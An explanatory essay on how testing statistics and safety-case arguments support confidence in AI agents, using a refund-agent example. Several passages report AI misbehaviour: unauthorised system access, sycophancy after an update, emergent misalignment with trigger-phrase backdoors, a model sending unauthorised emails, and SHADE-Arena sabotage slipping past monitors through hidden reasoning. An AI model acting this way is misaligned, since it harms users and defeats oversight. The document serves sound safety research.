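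Researchers who test AI models doubt that their samples are good enough. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the settings tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* offers some encouraging evidence from a study in which models that scored better on an evaluation also tended to behave better in production, even though some could tell that they were being tested. That supports using the evaluation to choose between two models, but not to estimate how often either will fail, because both could fail ten times as often in use as in testing and still rank in the same order.

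The calculations also assume that the checkers recognise every failure. If the shop's staff notice only half of the harmful actions, the test rules out rates above 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. If they notice a tenth, it rules out only rates above 1 in 100. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a miss, in which a search of test records found three cases of Claude gaining unauthorised access to outside systems but overlooked a set of records containing a fourth.

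A testing team can measure how well its checkers detect failures by planting known failures among the outputs they review. If the checkers catch 45 out of 50, the upper bound on the failure rate needs only a modest correction. But they may be much worse at catching kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant.

### Failures that come in clusters

People most easily overlook the assumption that the tests are independent. If the shop had produced its 3,000 tasks by rewording 100 customer requests 30 times each, and the agent always treated rewordings alike, the shop would effectively have run only 100 tests. Those would rule out failure rates above about 1 in 34.

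Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list reasons software failures cluster. Difficult inputs tend to arrive together, as when an aircraft flies into a storm. A first failure can also corrupt a program's internal state and make the next one more likely. Their statistical model has two unknowns, how often the system fails and how likely it is to fail again right after a failure, and they apply the conservative method to both.

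Some of their results look paradoxical. Unless the assessor has enough confidence before testing begins, a long run of successes will eventually lower her confidence that the system is reliable enough. In some cases, seeing a few failures would leave her more confident than seeing none.

Suppose, for example, that the refund agent starts with a corrupted memory one time in 500, and that when it does, it makes a harmful refund on every task in that session. Averaged over many starts, this agent fails once in 500 tasks. If the staff start it once and run 3,000 tasks in that session, it has a 99.8 percent chance of completing them all without a failure. A much better agent, which fails independently once in 10,000 tasks, has only a 74 percent chance. A clean result is therefore evidence for the worse agent. A manager who was 90 percent sure she had the better one, and considered no other possibility,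 should drop to 87 percent after 3,000 clean tasks and to 31 percent after 30,000.

A single harmful refund in the middle of the session, with no failures before or after it, would show that the staff had the better agent, because the one with the memory fault never fails just once. The staff could also restart the agent before each task. The agent with the memory fault would then pass all 3,000 tasks only about once in 400 attempts.

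Salako and Zhao find that assuming independence sometimes still gives claims that are cautious enough, and part of their work is to identify when. But Salako and Muhammad cite this line of research as showing that small departures from independence can make a big difference. A developer who reports 3,000 clean tasks should therefore say how many separate sessions, customers and original requests they came from.

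### Records that leave out the kind of failure

An accurate count of failures can still mislead if it combines different kinds of failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a driverless car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They compare an assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred with one whose records don't distinguish the two.

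If no failures have occurred, both assessors need the same number of clean decisions to reach 95 percent confidence, even though one has a less detailed record. After one failure, the assessor with the less detailed record can regain her confidence after enough further clean operation, but the other may never regain it.

This happens because the better-informed assessor's prior belief concerned only the total failure rate. It allowed that a good monitor might practically never make this particular kind of mistake, in which case the mistake must have come from a bad monitor. The assessor with the vague record can't consider this possibility, so she ends up more confident only because she knows less. If the better-informed assessor can also justify believing that even a good monitor will occasionally make each kind of mistake, a finite amount of clean operation is enough for her too.

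Permanent loss of confidence after one mistake is an extreme result, and it comes from assuming the worst about everything the assessor left unsaid. The underlying point is still sensible. A fairly good refund agent will occasionally refund a small sum by mistake. But if a refund above the limit goes through, the server-side check has failed, which undermines the manager's reasons for trusting the whole arrangement. If the log records both as "harmful action", a reader can't tell them apart. Salako and Muhammad also assume that people label the failures correctly, and they acknowledge that their model leaves out the challenge of doing so.

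### Forecasts from near misses

Pass-or-fail results discard information. If an agent has a 1 in 50 chance of doing harm on a task, a single run will usually show no harm, the same result as if the agent had no chance of doing harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) recovers some of this information by estimating each test query's "elicitation probability", the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Evaluators can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query, or calculate it directly from the model if the unwanted answer is a specific piece of text.

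Jones and colleagues then look at how the largest of these probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. In a set of 1,000 queries, the tenth highest probability roughly represents a one-in-100 query, and the highest represents a one-in-1,000 query. When each probability *q* is transformed to −log(−log *q*) and plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries, the top values tend to lie close to a straight line. They fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it to estimate the highest probability among, say, 100,000 queries.

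In their main experiment, they generated 100,000 queries designed to get instructions out of a model for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 from samples of 100 to 1,000, using two Claude models and the corresponding base models. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, rising to 86 percent when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the queries.

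The average forecast error over all these settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so a large ratio could still be a small absolute difference, but the ratio matters to a developer concerned with very rare harms.

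Jones and colleagues did better when forecasting how many queries would exceed a given danger threshold that no test query had reached. Their typical error on this task was a factor of six or seven, compared with a factor of thousands for the simpler method. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether the answers contained a key piece of the instructions. Their forecasts of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75 percent of cases.

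They also wrote 100,000 system prompts, standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job, and used multiple-choice questions to see which prompts led the model to seek power or resist being switched off. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had pushed that probability above 50 percent.

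These forecasts reach further than the rule of three because they also assume that the pattern among the ten worst test queries continues among queries the test never included. A refund agent might have a steady trend of near misses on ordinary complaints and a separate weakness for one phrase that no test task contains. The line would not predict failures caused by that phrase. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme cases, and they did not study attackers who adapt or any other change in the kind of query. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, whereas a popular model answers billions of queries.

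The paper lists uncertainty estimates as a possible improvement to the method. For now, the error figures are a rough guide to how much confidence a forecast deserves. Someone who forecasts the worst query in a similar setting should be about 72 percent confident that the truth is within a factor of ten of the forecast, or 86 percent under the better conditions.

### Does the test measure harm?

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), when a developer says a model is safer than the last one, the developer means that it scored better on a set of tests somebody built. The company adds that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The document discusses construct validity at length, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

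Refusal rates are its main example. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score on a test that counts refusals, but it would not give a person in crisis the support or directions to human help they needed. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan) reports that Anthropic wants developers to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. The refund agent could likewise get through 3,000 tasks without causing harm, as the shop defines it, by refusing every refund. The 1 in 1,000 bound would be correct, but the shop could not use it to estimate how often an agent that was useful to customers would cause harm.

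A model may answer the first message well and fail by the fifth, so Anthropic recommends judging whole conversations. Business Standard reports that under Anthropic's approach, a model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in a simulated conversation. Counting conversations also avoids the mistake of treating replies from the same conversation as independent trials. If 3,000 clean replies come from 600 conversations, the test has at most 600 independent trials and rules out failure rates above about 1 in 200 conversations.

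Developers increasingly use other AI models to grade the answers, which makes large tests affordable, but these graders can also miss failures. Business Standard gives the example of a grader that rates a response as safe because it includes a warning, even though it also includes harmful information. Anthropic recommends checking such graders against human experts. If experts also graded a few hundred of the answers, a developer could estimate how many failures the AI grader misses and correct the bound.

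According to Ryan, Anthropic also advises developers to report statistical uncertainty and to document each test's configuration so that others can repeat it. The need to report uncertainty is clearest when scores are close. Suppose one version of the refund agent takes six harmful actions in 3,000 tasks and the next version takes three. The shop could truthfully announce that it had halved the number of harmful actions. But if the two versions were equally safe and took nine harmful actions between them, the new one would still take three or fewer about one time in four by chance.

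## How do safety arguments combine many doubts into one level of confidence?

The refund agent's clean test rules out failure rates above 1 in 1,000 only if the tasks resembled real requests, the staff recognised every harmful action and the results were independent. If the shop's manager is 95 percent sure of each condition, her confidence that all three hold could be as low as 85 percent. Her full safety case would depend on many more claims, including some that no test can settle, such as the claim that the shop would switch off a profitable agent in an emergency. To give the board one figure for the whole case, she needs a rule for combining her doubts.

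Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 framework has rules for combining doubts but applies them last. Their paper *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) assesses confidence from four perspectives: whether the argument is logically sound, whether it survives challenge, what risks remain, and how probable the claims are.

### How Assurance 2.0 works

The developer first makes each step of the argument as close to deductive as possible. In a deductive step, the lower claims guarantee the upper one, whereas in an inductive step they only make it likely. For example, "the agent handles refunds, exchanges and address changes safely, so it handles all requests safely" is inductive. It becomes deductive if the manager adds a side-claim, a condition the step needs, that customers make no other kinds of request. She may still doubt this, but her doubt is now about a specific statement that somebody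 can check.

Evidence can't guarantee a claim in this way, so the team has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough. If it is, the team treats the claim as true for the rest of the argument. Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for "strong enough", so each team must choose its own.

The team then searches for defeaters, which come in three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a customer log that shows a wrongful refund. An undermining defeater is a problem with the quality of the evidence, such as half the test records being missing. An undercutting defeater is a reason why good evidence doesn't support the claim, such as test tasks that come from a year when nobody sent doctored photographs. Until the team resolves a defeater, the claim it affects is unsupported, and so is every claim above it.

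The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend having other people argue against it, first inside the company and then outside. They cite a missile defence system in which external reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. One person involved thought it helped that the reviewers had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

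Some doubts will remain, and the team must decide openly whether to accept them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, assess each doubt by how likely it is to matter and how bad the result could be. The team has to remove or reduce any doubt that poses a serious risk. Minor doubts are acceptable in small numbers. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks code might be tolerable when a hundred would not be.

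The team assigns probabilities only after that. Bloomfield and Rushby insist on this order because a calculation can't repair a bad argument. If the manager forgot that customers also ask about gift cards, multiplying her confidence in the other three kinds of request would not reveal the omission.

### The sum of doubts and the product

Doubt in a claim is 1 minus the confidence in it. The sum-of-doubts rule adds the doubts in everything a claim depends on and subtracts the total from 1. The product rule multiplies the confidences. If a claim depends on three conditions, each with 95 percent confidence, the sum-of-doubts rule gives 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 85 percent, and the product rule gives 0.95³ = 85.7 percent.

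The product rule assumes that the conditions are independent. Summing the doubts doesn't require this assumption, although Barrett and colleagues write that it does. The chance that at least one condition fails can never exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing, however they are related. Subtracting that sum from one therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for the probability that all the conditions hold.

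Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on part of the cyber-misuse case by Goemans and colleagues, where the developer relies on monitoring and an emergency plan to deal with novel attacks. They expanded this part with a hypothetical claim that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. It rests on seven components, to which they gave made-up confidences:

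| Component | Confidence | Doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 60% | 40% |
| Side-claim about the evidence for detection | 80% | 20% |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days | 90% | 10% |
| Side-claim about the evidence for revision | 90% | 10% |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day | 80% | 20% |
| Side-claim that tests of the shutdown were realistic | 70% | 30% |
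| Side-claim that the three stages follow without delay | 80% | 20% |

The doubts add up to 150 percent, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives a confidence of −50 percent, which Barrett and colleagues round up to zero. Multiplying the individual confidences gives 17 percent. No one would release the system on the basis of either figure, although most of the individual confidences seem fairly high.

They then asked how high seven equal confidences would have to be to give an overall confidence of 95 percent. If the doubts are added, each component can have a doubt of at most 0.05 / 7 = 0.00714, so its confidence must be at least 99.29 percent. If the confidences are multiplied, *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* = 99.27 percent. Either way, the developer needs about 99.3 percent confidence in each component, including a prediction that its executives would shut down a valuable product within a day. If the whole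 safety case had 70 components, each would need about 99.93 percent.

The two rules almost agree here because small doubts rarely coincide. With larger doubts, the combined confidence depends heavily on how they overlap. With the confidences in the table, the probability that all seven components hold could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent. Summing the doubts gives the bottom of this range, so a result of zero doesn't mean the claim is certainly false.

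Both rules also penalise thoroughness. A developer who is 95 percent confident in one vague step scores higher than one who splits the step into ten explicit parts and is 99 percent confident in each, because 0.99¹⁰ is about 90 percent. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the result by hand to compensate. Barrett and colleagues object that these adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

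### Language models as a panel of experts

Barrett and colleagues had no access to human experts who could supply the confidences, so they tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Their panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in 40 roles such as macroeconomist and regulatory policy analyst. The panel stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose estimates had changed least between rounds. This weighting would also favor a copy whose estimates changed little because it ignored the others' reasons.

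The panel's validation test used 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended and since resolved. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, who in some cases had over six months' more information. It also gave less extreme probabilities. The panel tended to disagree more on questions it got wrong, but the statistical evidence for this was borderline.

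This result is encouraging for ordinary forecasts, but the seven-component calculation needs probabilities above 99 percent. The panel's 100 questions are far too few to check such probabilities, because even if a calibrated panel answered all of them with 99.3 percent confidence, it would expect less than one mistake. A panel that avoids extreme probabilities may also be unable to give the required confidence when it is justified.

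Barrett and colleagues next asked the panel how likely each defeater in the cyber case was to hold up. The panel's estimates were 71 percent for the worry that cyber risks could outpace monitoring, 67 percent for the worry that developers have incentives not to shut a system down, and 19 percent for the worry that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning. Over ten runs, the estimates for each defeater had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 points. The procedure is therefore reproducible, but 50 copies of one model share the same training and can all make the same mistake. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining models with human experts, who could add recent information.

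They acknowledge other limits. Detection, revision and shutdown may not be independent, because they may rely on the same budget and staff. Accepting a residual doubt requires an estimate of the risk it poses, but nobody can estimate the harm from an unimagined type of attack. There is also no agreed level of confidence at which a developer may release a system. They agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the results are more useful for comparing arguments than as absolute figures, and think a detailed shared understanding between developers and regulators may be a more realistic aim.

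### Different arguments need different rules

By December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either rule for general use. The results were always very low for large cases and hardly depended on what the argument was. They now choose a rule according to why a claim has several sub-claims. Their example has three, with confidences of 90, 85 and 80 percent:

| How the sub-claims support the main claim | Rule | Confidence |
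| --- | --- | --- |
| All must hold, and nobody knows how they are related | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Product | 61% |
| Each stage depends on the success of the one before | Product of conditional probabilities | 76% |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| All address the same concern, but their doubts overlap completely | Highest single confidence | 90% |
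| All address the same concern in independent ways | Product of the doubts, subtracted from 1 | 99.7% |

The third row also uses conditional probabilities of 89 percent for the second stage and 95 percent for the third. The doubt ranges from 45 percent to 0.3 percent depending on the rule, a factor of 150, so picking the wrong rule can cause a far bigger error than misjudging a sub-claim by a few points.

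Barrett and colleagues' three stages belong in the third row. Detection has to succeed before revision can start, and the developer shuts the system down only after revision. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the original estimate for each stage is already conditional on the earlier stages working. If so, multiplying the estimates is exact and doesn't require the stages to be independent. Bloomfield and Rushby get 22 percent rather than 17 percent because they leave out the side-claim about delays.

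The weighted average is easy to misuse. In another of their examples, 60 percent of the risk comes from one hazard, 30 percent from a second and 10 percent from everything else, and confidence that the system will cope with each is 90, 95 and 80 percent respectively. The average, 90.5 percent, is a sensible level of confidence that the system will cope with whichever hazard comes up. Confidence that it will cope with all of them can't exceed the 80 percent for the last group.

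If a developer wants the conclusion to include a number, such as a maximum failure rate, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to state probabilities in the claims themselves. The shop's manager would then claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 and justify it with the statistics from her test, which suit her case better than a general rule for arguments.

### When two lines of argument share an assumption

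The last row of the table appeals to developers because a second line of argument seems to remove most of the doubt left by the first. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of software engineers who want to show that a program contains no unreachable code. They are 95 percent confident from testing and 90 percent confident from static analysis, which examines the code without running it. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5 percent of 10 percent, so the combined confidence is 99.5 percent.

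The combined figure depends heavily on whether the lines are independent. With two lines at 49 percent each, the same rule gives 74 percent, but the true figure could be as low as 49 percent if both remove the same doubts, or as high as 98 percent if they remove entirely different ones.

Suppose the refund shop has two reasons to believe that its agent rarely pays people who aren't entitled to refunds: the clean test and an audit of refunds during a month's trial. Either one alone would make the manager 90 percent confident, so she tells the board that she is 99 percent confident given both. But neither reason is any good if her staff can't recognise a doctored photograph, and she thinks there is an 8 percent chance that they can't.

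The other doubts about each line then total about 2.2 percent, and the chance that both lines fail for separate reasons is about 0.05 percent. Her total doubt is just over 8 percent. The audit has raised her confidence from 90 to about 92 percent instead of 99, and more audits by the same staff could not raise it above 92 percent. Testing the staff with doctored photographs would help much more.

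A Bayesian network can represent such connections. It is a diagram of claims with arrows showing which ones affect others, plus a table of conditional probabilities for each claim. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Littlewood and Wright, who used one for an argument with two legs, testing and formal verification (a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification). Both legs can lead to the wrong conclusion if the specification is wrong.

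Bloomfield and Rushby's own example has the same weakness. Engineers derive the software from the same specification as the oracle, which judges whether each test passed. With their invented probabilities, a faulty system passes the tests 33 percent of the time. This falls to 13 percent if the engineers first check the shared specification by requiring evidence that it is easy to test against.

An assessor who is unsure whether two lines of evidence are independent should also avoid discounting their combined confidence too heavily. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose 90 percent confidence that testing and static analysis are independent enough, and multiply it by the 99.5 percent combined confidence that independence would justify, to get 89.5 percent. That is less than the 95 percent from testing alone, even though static analysis found nothing wrong. The calculation assumes that any dependence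 makes both methods worthless. If testing still justifies 95 percent confidence when the methods are dependent, the combined figure should be 0.9 × 99.5 + 0.1 × 95, or about 99 percent.

### Other ways to express confidence in an argument

Some safety engineers combine doubts using Baconian probability, named after the philosopher Francis Bacon, instead of ordinary probability. It counts how many of the listed doubts the developer has resolved. If the refund team lists ten doubts and resolves eight, its confidence is 8 out of 10, but this does not mean the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe. The count is easy to understand and shows how much work remains.

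Counting resolved doubts also rewards teams for searching less thoroughly. A team that thinks of four doubts and resolves them all gets a full score, while a team that resolves 18 out of 20 does not. A trivial doubt counts as much as a fatal one. It is also unclear whether resolving a doubt adds confidence or only restores what the doubt took away, and Barrett and colleagues leave that question open.

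Dempster–Shafer theory separates disbelief from ignorance. For example, a reviewer might assign 60 percent of her belief to the agent being safe and 10 percent to its being unsafe, and leave 30 percent uncommitted. Her belief in safety is then 60 percent, and its "plausibility", the most her belief could rise to if all the uncommitted part went to "safe", is 90 percent. Subjective logic adds a base rate for dividing the uncommitted part. With a base rate of 50 percent, half of the 30 percent goes to "safe", which gives a single probability of 75 percent. Recording the uncommitted part separately distinguishes the coin tossed 1,000 times from the untested one, because almost none of the belief about the first coin is uncommitted.

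Dempster-Shafer theory can produce strange results when it combines conflicting opinions. Suppose one reviewer gives 99 percent to "safe" and 1 percent to "minor fault", while another gives 99 percent to "dangerous" and 1 percent to "minor fault". Dempster's rule discards every combination in which the reviewers contradict each other. Only the combination in which both choose "minor fault" remains, and the rule scales it up from 0.01 percent to 100 percent, giving complete certainty in an answer that both reviewers thought very unlikely. Users can avoid this by first discounting each reviewer's opinion for unreliability, but then they must decide how much to discount it.

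A developer can also write a confidence argument separate from the safety argument. The shop's safety argument would be that the agent passed 3,000 tasks, so its failure rate is low. The confidence argument would contain the reasons to trust that inference, such as that staff drew the tasks from last month's requests and caught 45 of 50 planted failures. This keeps the main argument short and requires no invented numbers. However, it doesn't give the board an overall level of confidence, and a busy reader may skip the confidence argument. Assurance 2.0 puts the same reasons into side-claims, where readers of the main argument will see them.

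### Is the exercise useful if the number is unreliable?

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined 12 published methods for quantifying confidence, including six that used Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar and five that used Bayesian networks. They found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. The methods' inventors usually offered one example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past systems. Graydon and Holloway also found cases where the methods gave implausible answers.

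Averaging confidences can hide a failure that undermines the whole argument. Bloomfield and Rushby average confidences of 99 percent in a specification, 97 percent in the test results and 92 percent in the oracle, and get 96 percent. If the oracle were certainly broken, the test results would be meaningless, but the average would still be 65 percent. They say they check an argument for soundness before calculating anything, so a broken oracle would already have stopped them. They also use this example to show why complicated dependencies call for a Bayesian network.

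They and Barrett and colleagues offer a more modest defence, that a calculation can improve an argument even when nobody should trust the final number. In the cyber example, Barrett and colleagues compared two defeaters, evidence that past attacks went unnoticed for weeks and evidence that companies under pressure don't follow their shutdown plans. Removing the first would raise overall confidence from 17 to 25 percent, while removing the second would raise it only to 20 percent. Under the product rule, this ranking depends only on how much each defeater affects its own component, so it would hold even if the confidences in the other five components were completely wrong. The sum of doubts gives zero in both cases, so it can't rank the defeaters.

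This is a good reason to use such numbers to decide what to work on next. The broader claim that teams who calculate confidence write better safety cases rests on worked examples by the people who developed or applied the method. Graydon and Holloway's complaint about missing experiments applies to this claim too.

Many practitioners are unconvinced by numerical methods. In the interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, critics doubted, among other things, that anyone could reliably turn qualitative evidence into a single figure. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them. At most two of the 19 practitioners named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence, so the interviews provide little evidence of how well it works for people who use it. An engineer who distrusts the final figure could still benefit from listing the side-claims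 and asking which one she believes least.

Both verbal and numerical statements of confidence have misled decision-makers. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which contributed to its failure. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had serious concerns about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were much too low. A number accompanied by an explicit list of doubts guards against both mistakes better than a number or a phrase alone.

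Feakins and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that developers write safety cases for advanced AI only after building the system. They make the same complaint about relying on tests of the finished product. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the developer has already done. A precise confidence figure could make this worse by making a weak case look scientific.

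The cyber example suggests that working out confidence can also have the opposite effect. Barrett and colleagues expanded the claim that Feakins and colleagues had criticised for its missing argument. To assign probabilities, Barrett and colleagues had to write down how quickly the developer must detect an attack, how quickly it must act, and why losses would stay below a billion dollars in the meantime. This made it obvious that detecting every novel attack within one day was hard to believe. A developer that did this work during design could still add an independent authority with the power to shut the system down, a change Barrett and colleagues suggest. Doing it just before release leaves less time for such changes, so the complaint about timing still stands.

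An executive can also approve a well-made argument without understanding it, especially if AI wrote much of it. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues proposed that decision-makers produce a "Personal Understanding Statement" and take tests to support it. Decision-makers should be able to trace the reasoning, explain it in their own words, challenge it, say how it would need to change, and predict how weaker evidence would affect the case. For example, an executive responsible for the cyber case should be able to say without help that it depends heavily on detecting attacks within a day.

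In other tests, the decision-maker would defend the case without AI assistance or find the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument. She would also keep a list of what she doesn't understand and record whether her decision depends on each item. Barrett and colleagues devised these tests for their imaginary robotics company but have not yet given them to anyone.

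## Does confidence in one version carry over to the next?

The manager's 3,000 clean tasks were all run on one version of her refund agent. Suppose a month after release, the supplier replaces the underlying language model with a newer one that it calls an improvement. The prompt, the payment tool and the refund limit stay the same. Repeating the whole test would take her staff another 100 hours, so she wants to know how much of her confidence she can keep if they don't.

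### How much updates change behaviour

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. The marks were easy to delete, so GPT-4 had hardly become worse at programming, but a product that ran the code automatically would have stopped working.

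OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o caused ChatGPT to flatter its users and encourage their rash decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. The company said its standard tests had looked good and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the favourable results.

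Even narrow training can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of coding answers with undisclosed security holes. When they asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. In another variant, the model misbehaved only when a trigger phrase was present, so a test without that phrase would have found nothing wrong.

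Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a related experiment, in which cheating on training tasks led to other kinds of misbehaviour. The resulting model misbehaved only in some settings and did not seem to be pursuing any particular goal. Anthropic also reports that small changes to its normal training have not readily produced models with subtle or consistent bad goals. In one study, researchers who deliberately gave a model a hidden goal needed a lot of extra training to stop it from confessing. These results suggest that accidental changes for the worse are more likely to be obvious than subtle, but this helps only if someone tests for the behaviour that changed.

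The same report compares Claude Opus 4.6 with earlier models. Opus 4.6's overall rate of misaligned behaviour was about the same as that of the best recent models, but some behaviours had changed. When operating a computer, it was sometimes too eager to finish a task and, in rare cases, sent emails nobody had authorised. It was also less likely to refuse to help with AI safety research.

An update can look safer or less safe than the previous version depending on the test conditions. Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models (2025) gives results from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious. When the monitor could read the models' reasoning, Claude Sonnet 3.7 succeeded 11 percent of the time and its successor, Claude Opus 4, never succeeded, because it kept mentioning the side task.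 When the models could reason in a hidden scratchpad, Sonnet 3.7 succeeded 16 percent of the time and Opus 4 succeeded 26 percent of the time.

### What an update costs in confidence

Suppose the manager is 95 percent confident that the old agent's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. She is also 90 percent confident that the updated agent fails no more often than the old one. If both beliefs are true, the new agent's failure rate is also at most 1 in 1,000. The chance that at least one belief is false is at most 5 + 10 = 15 percent, so she can be at least 85 percent confident in that claim. Her confidence could reasonably be higher, because the update might have repaired an agent that was worse than she thought.

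If she accepts five such updates without new tests, the confidence she can guarantee falls to 95 − 5 × 10 = 45 percent. Her confidence would be 0.95 × 0.9⁵, or about 56 percent, if the doubts are independent. It could be as high as 90 percent if they all have the same cause, such as the supplier never testing its models on doctored photographs. To guarantee 90 percent after five updates, she would need 99 percent confidence in each. With weekly updates, she would need about 99.9 percent in each to guarantee the same figure after a year.

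Past updates are unlikely to justify so much confidence. Under the rule that Littlewood and Strigini used for development methods, eight harmless updates would support 90 percent confidence that the ninth will be harmless. Supporting 99 percent would take 98 harmless updates, each of them checked.

A short retest helps less than one might hope. If the new agent completes 300 fresh tasks without a harmful action, this rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the original test. How much the retest adds to her 85 percent confidence depends on what a bad update would look like. Suppose that a good version fails once in 1,000 tasks:

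| Failure rate after a bad update | Chance that it passes 300 tasks | Confidence after a clean retest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 99% |
| 1 in 500 | 55% | 88% |
| Just above 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 85% |

The retest is therefore worth doing as a check for disasters, but it will usually miss an update that doubles the failure rate.

### Counting failures after a fix

Developers often update a system because it failed. Suppose testers find that an agent issued a harmful refund, engineers change the agent to prevent this, and testing starts again. It seems cautious to treat the repaired agent as a new product, ignoring its earlier successes and requiring it to pass the full test.

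Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, show that restarting the test from zero after each failure can be less cautious than it seems. In their example, a nuclear reactor's protection software must handle 4,602 simulated emergencies, or demands, without failure to support 99 percent confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. If engineers can resubmit the software as often as they like, it will eventually pass by luck, whatever its true failure rate.

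They therefore carry the failure over into the next test. They assume that the fix leaves the failure rate unchanged and calculate confidence from all the demands and failures so far. With one failure, the software needs 6,635 demands in total instead of 4,602, so the length of the second test depends on when the failure happened:

| Demand on which the first test failed | Further clean demands needed |
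| --- | --- |
| 1st | 6,634 |
| 1,000th | 5,635 |
| 2,033rd | 4,602 |
| 4,602nd | 2,033 |

An early failure suggests that the software is poor, so the repaired version needs a longer test than a new product would. The repair earns no credit because the fault that caused the failure may have accounted for only a tiny part of the failure rate.

Littlewood and Wright prefer to set the target as a probability of getting through a given amount of future use. For software that runs continuously and has failed *j* times in *t* hours, the probability of no failure in the next *t*₀ hours is

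(*t* / (*t* + *t*₀))^(*j* + 1).

Each failure multiplies the probability by the same fraction again, so the total running time needed roughly doubles after one failure and triples after two. The result is similar for separate demands. To have a 99 percent chance of handling the next 46 demands without failure, the software must first handle 4,602 without failure. If it fails on the last of them, it must handle another 4,627, and with this kind of target each further failure makes the next test longer again.

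These figures assume that every failure rate was initially equally likely. Salako and Muhammad recalculated them with conservative Bayesian inference. In their examples, the software needs five to eleven times as many demands. With some starting beliefs, no amount of success after a single failure is enough.

Neither calculation allows for a fix that makes the software worse. Littlewood and Wright admit this and note that there is no limit to how much damage a new fault could do. The omission matters more for a retrained language model, whose behaviour may change on tasks unrelated to the original failure. For such a model, their numbers are better read as the minimum testing a developer should do after a fix.

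### Using the old version's clean record

Zhao and colleagues allow for a change that makes a system worse. In their driverless-car example, the company releases a new version after the old one has driven 69 million miles without a death, the distance it needed for 95 percent confidence. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If it is 99 percent confident of that, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death to reach 95 percent confidence in the new version. If it is 80 percent confident, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed.

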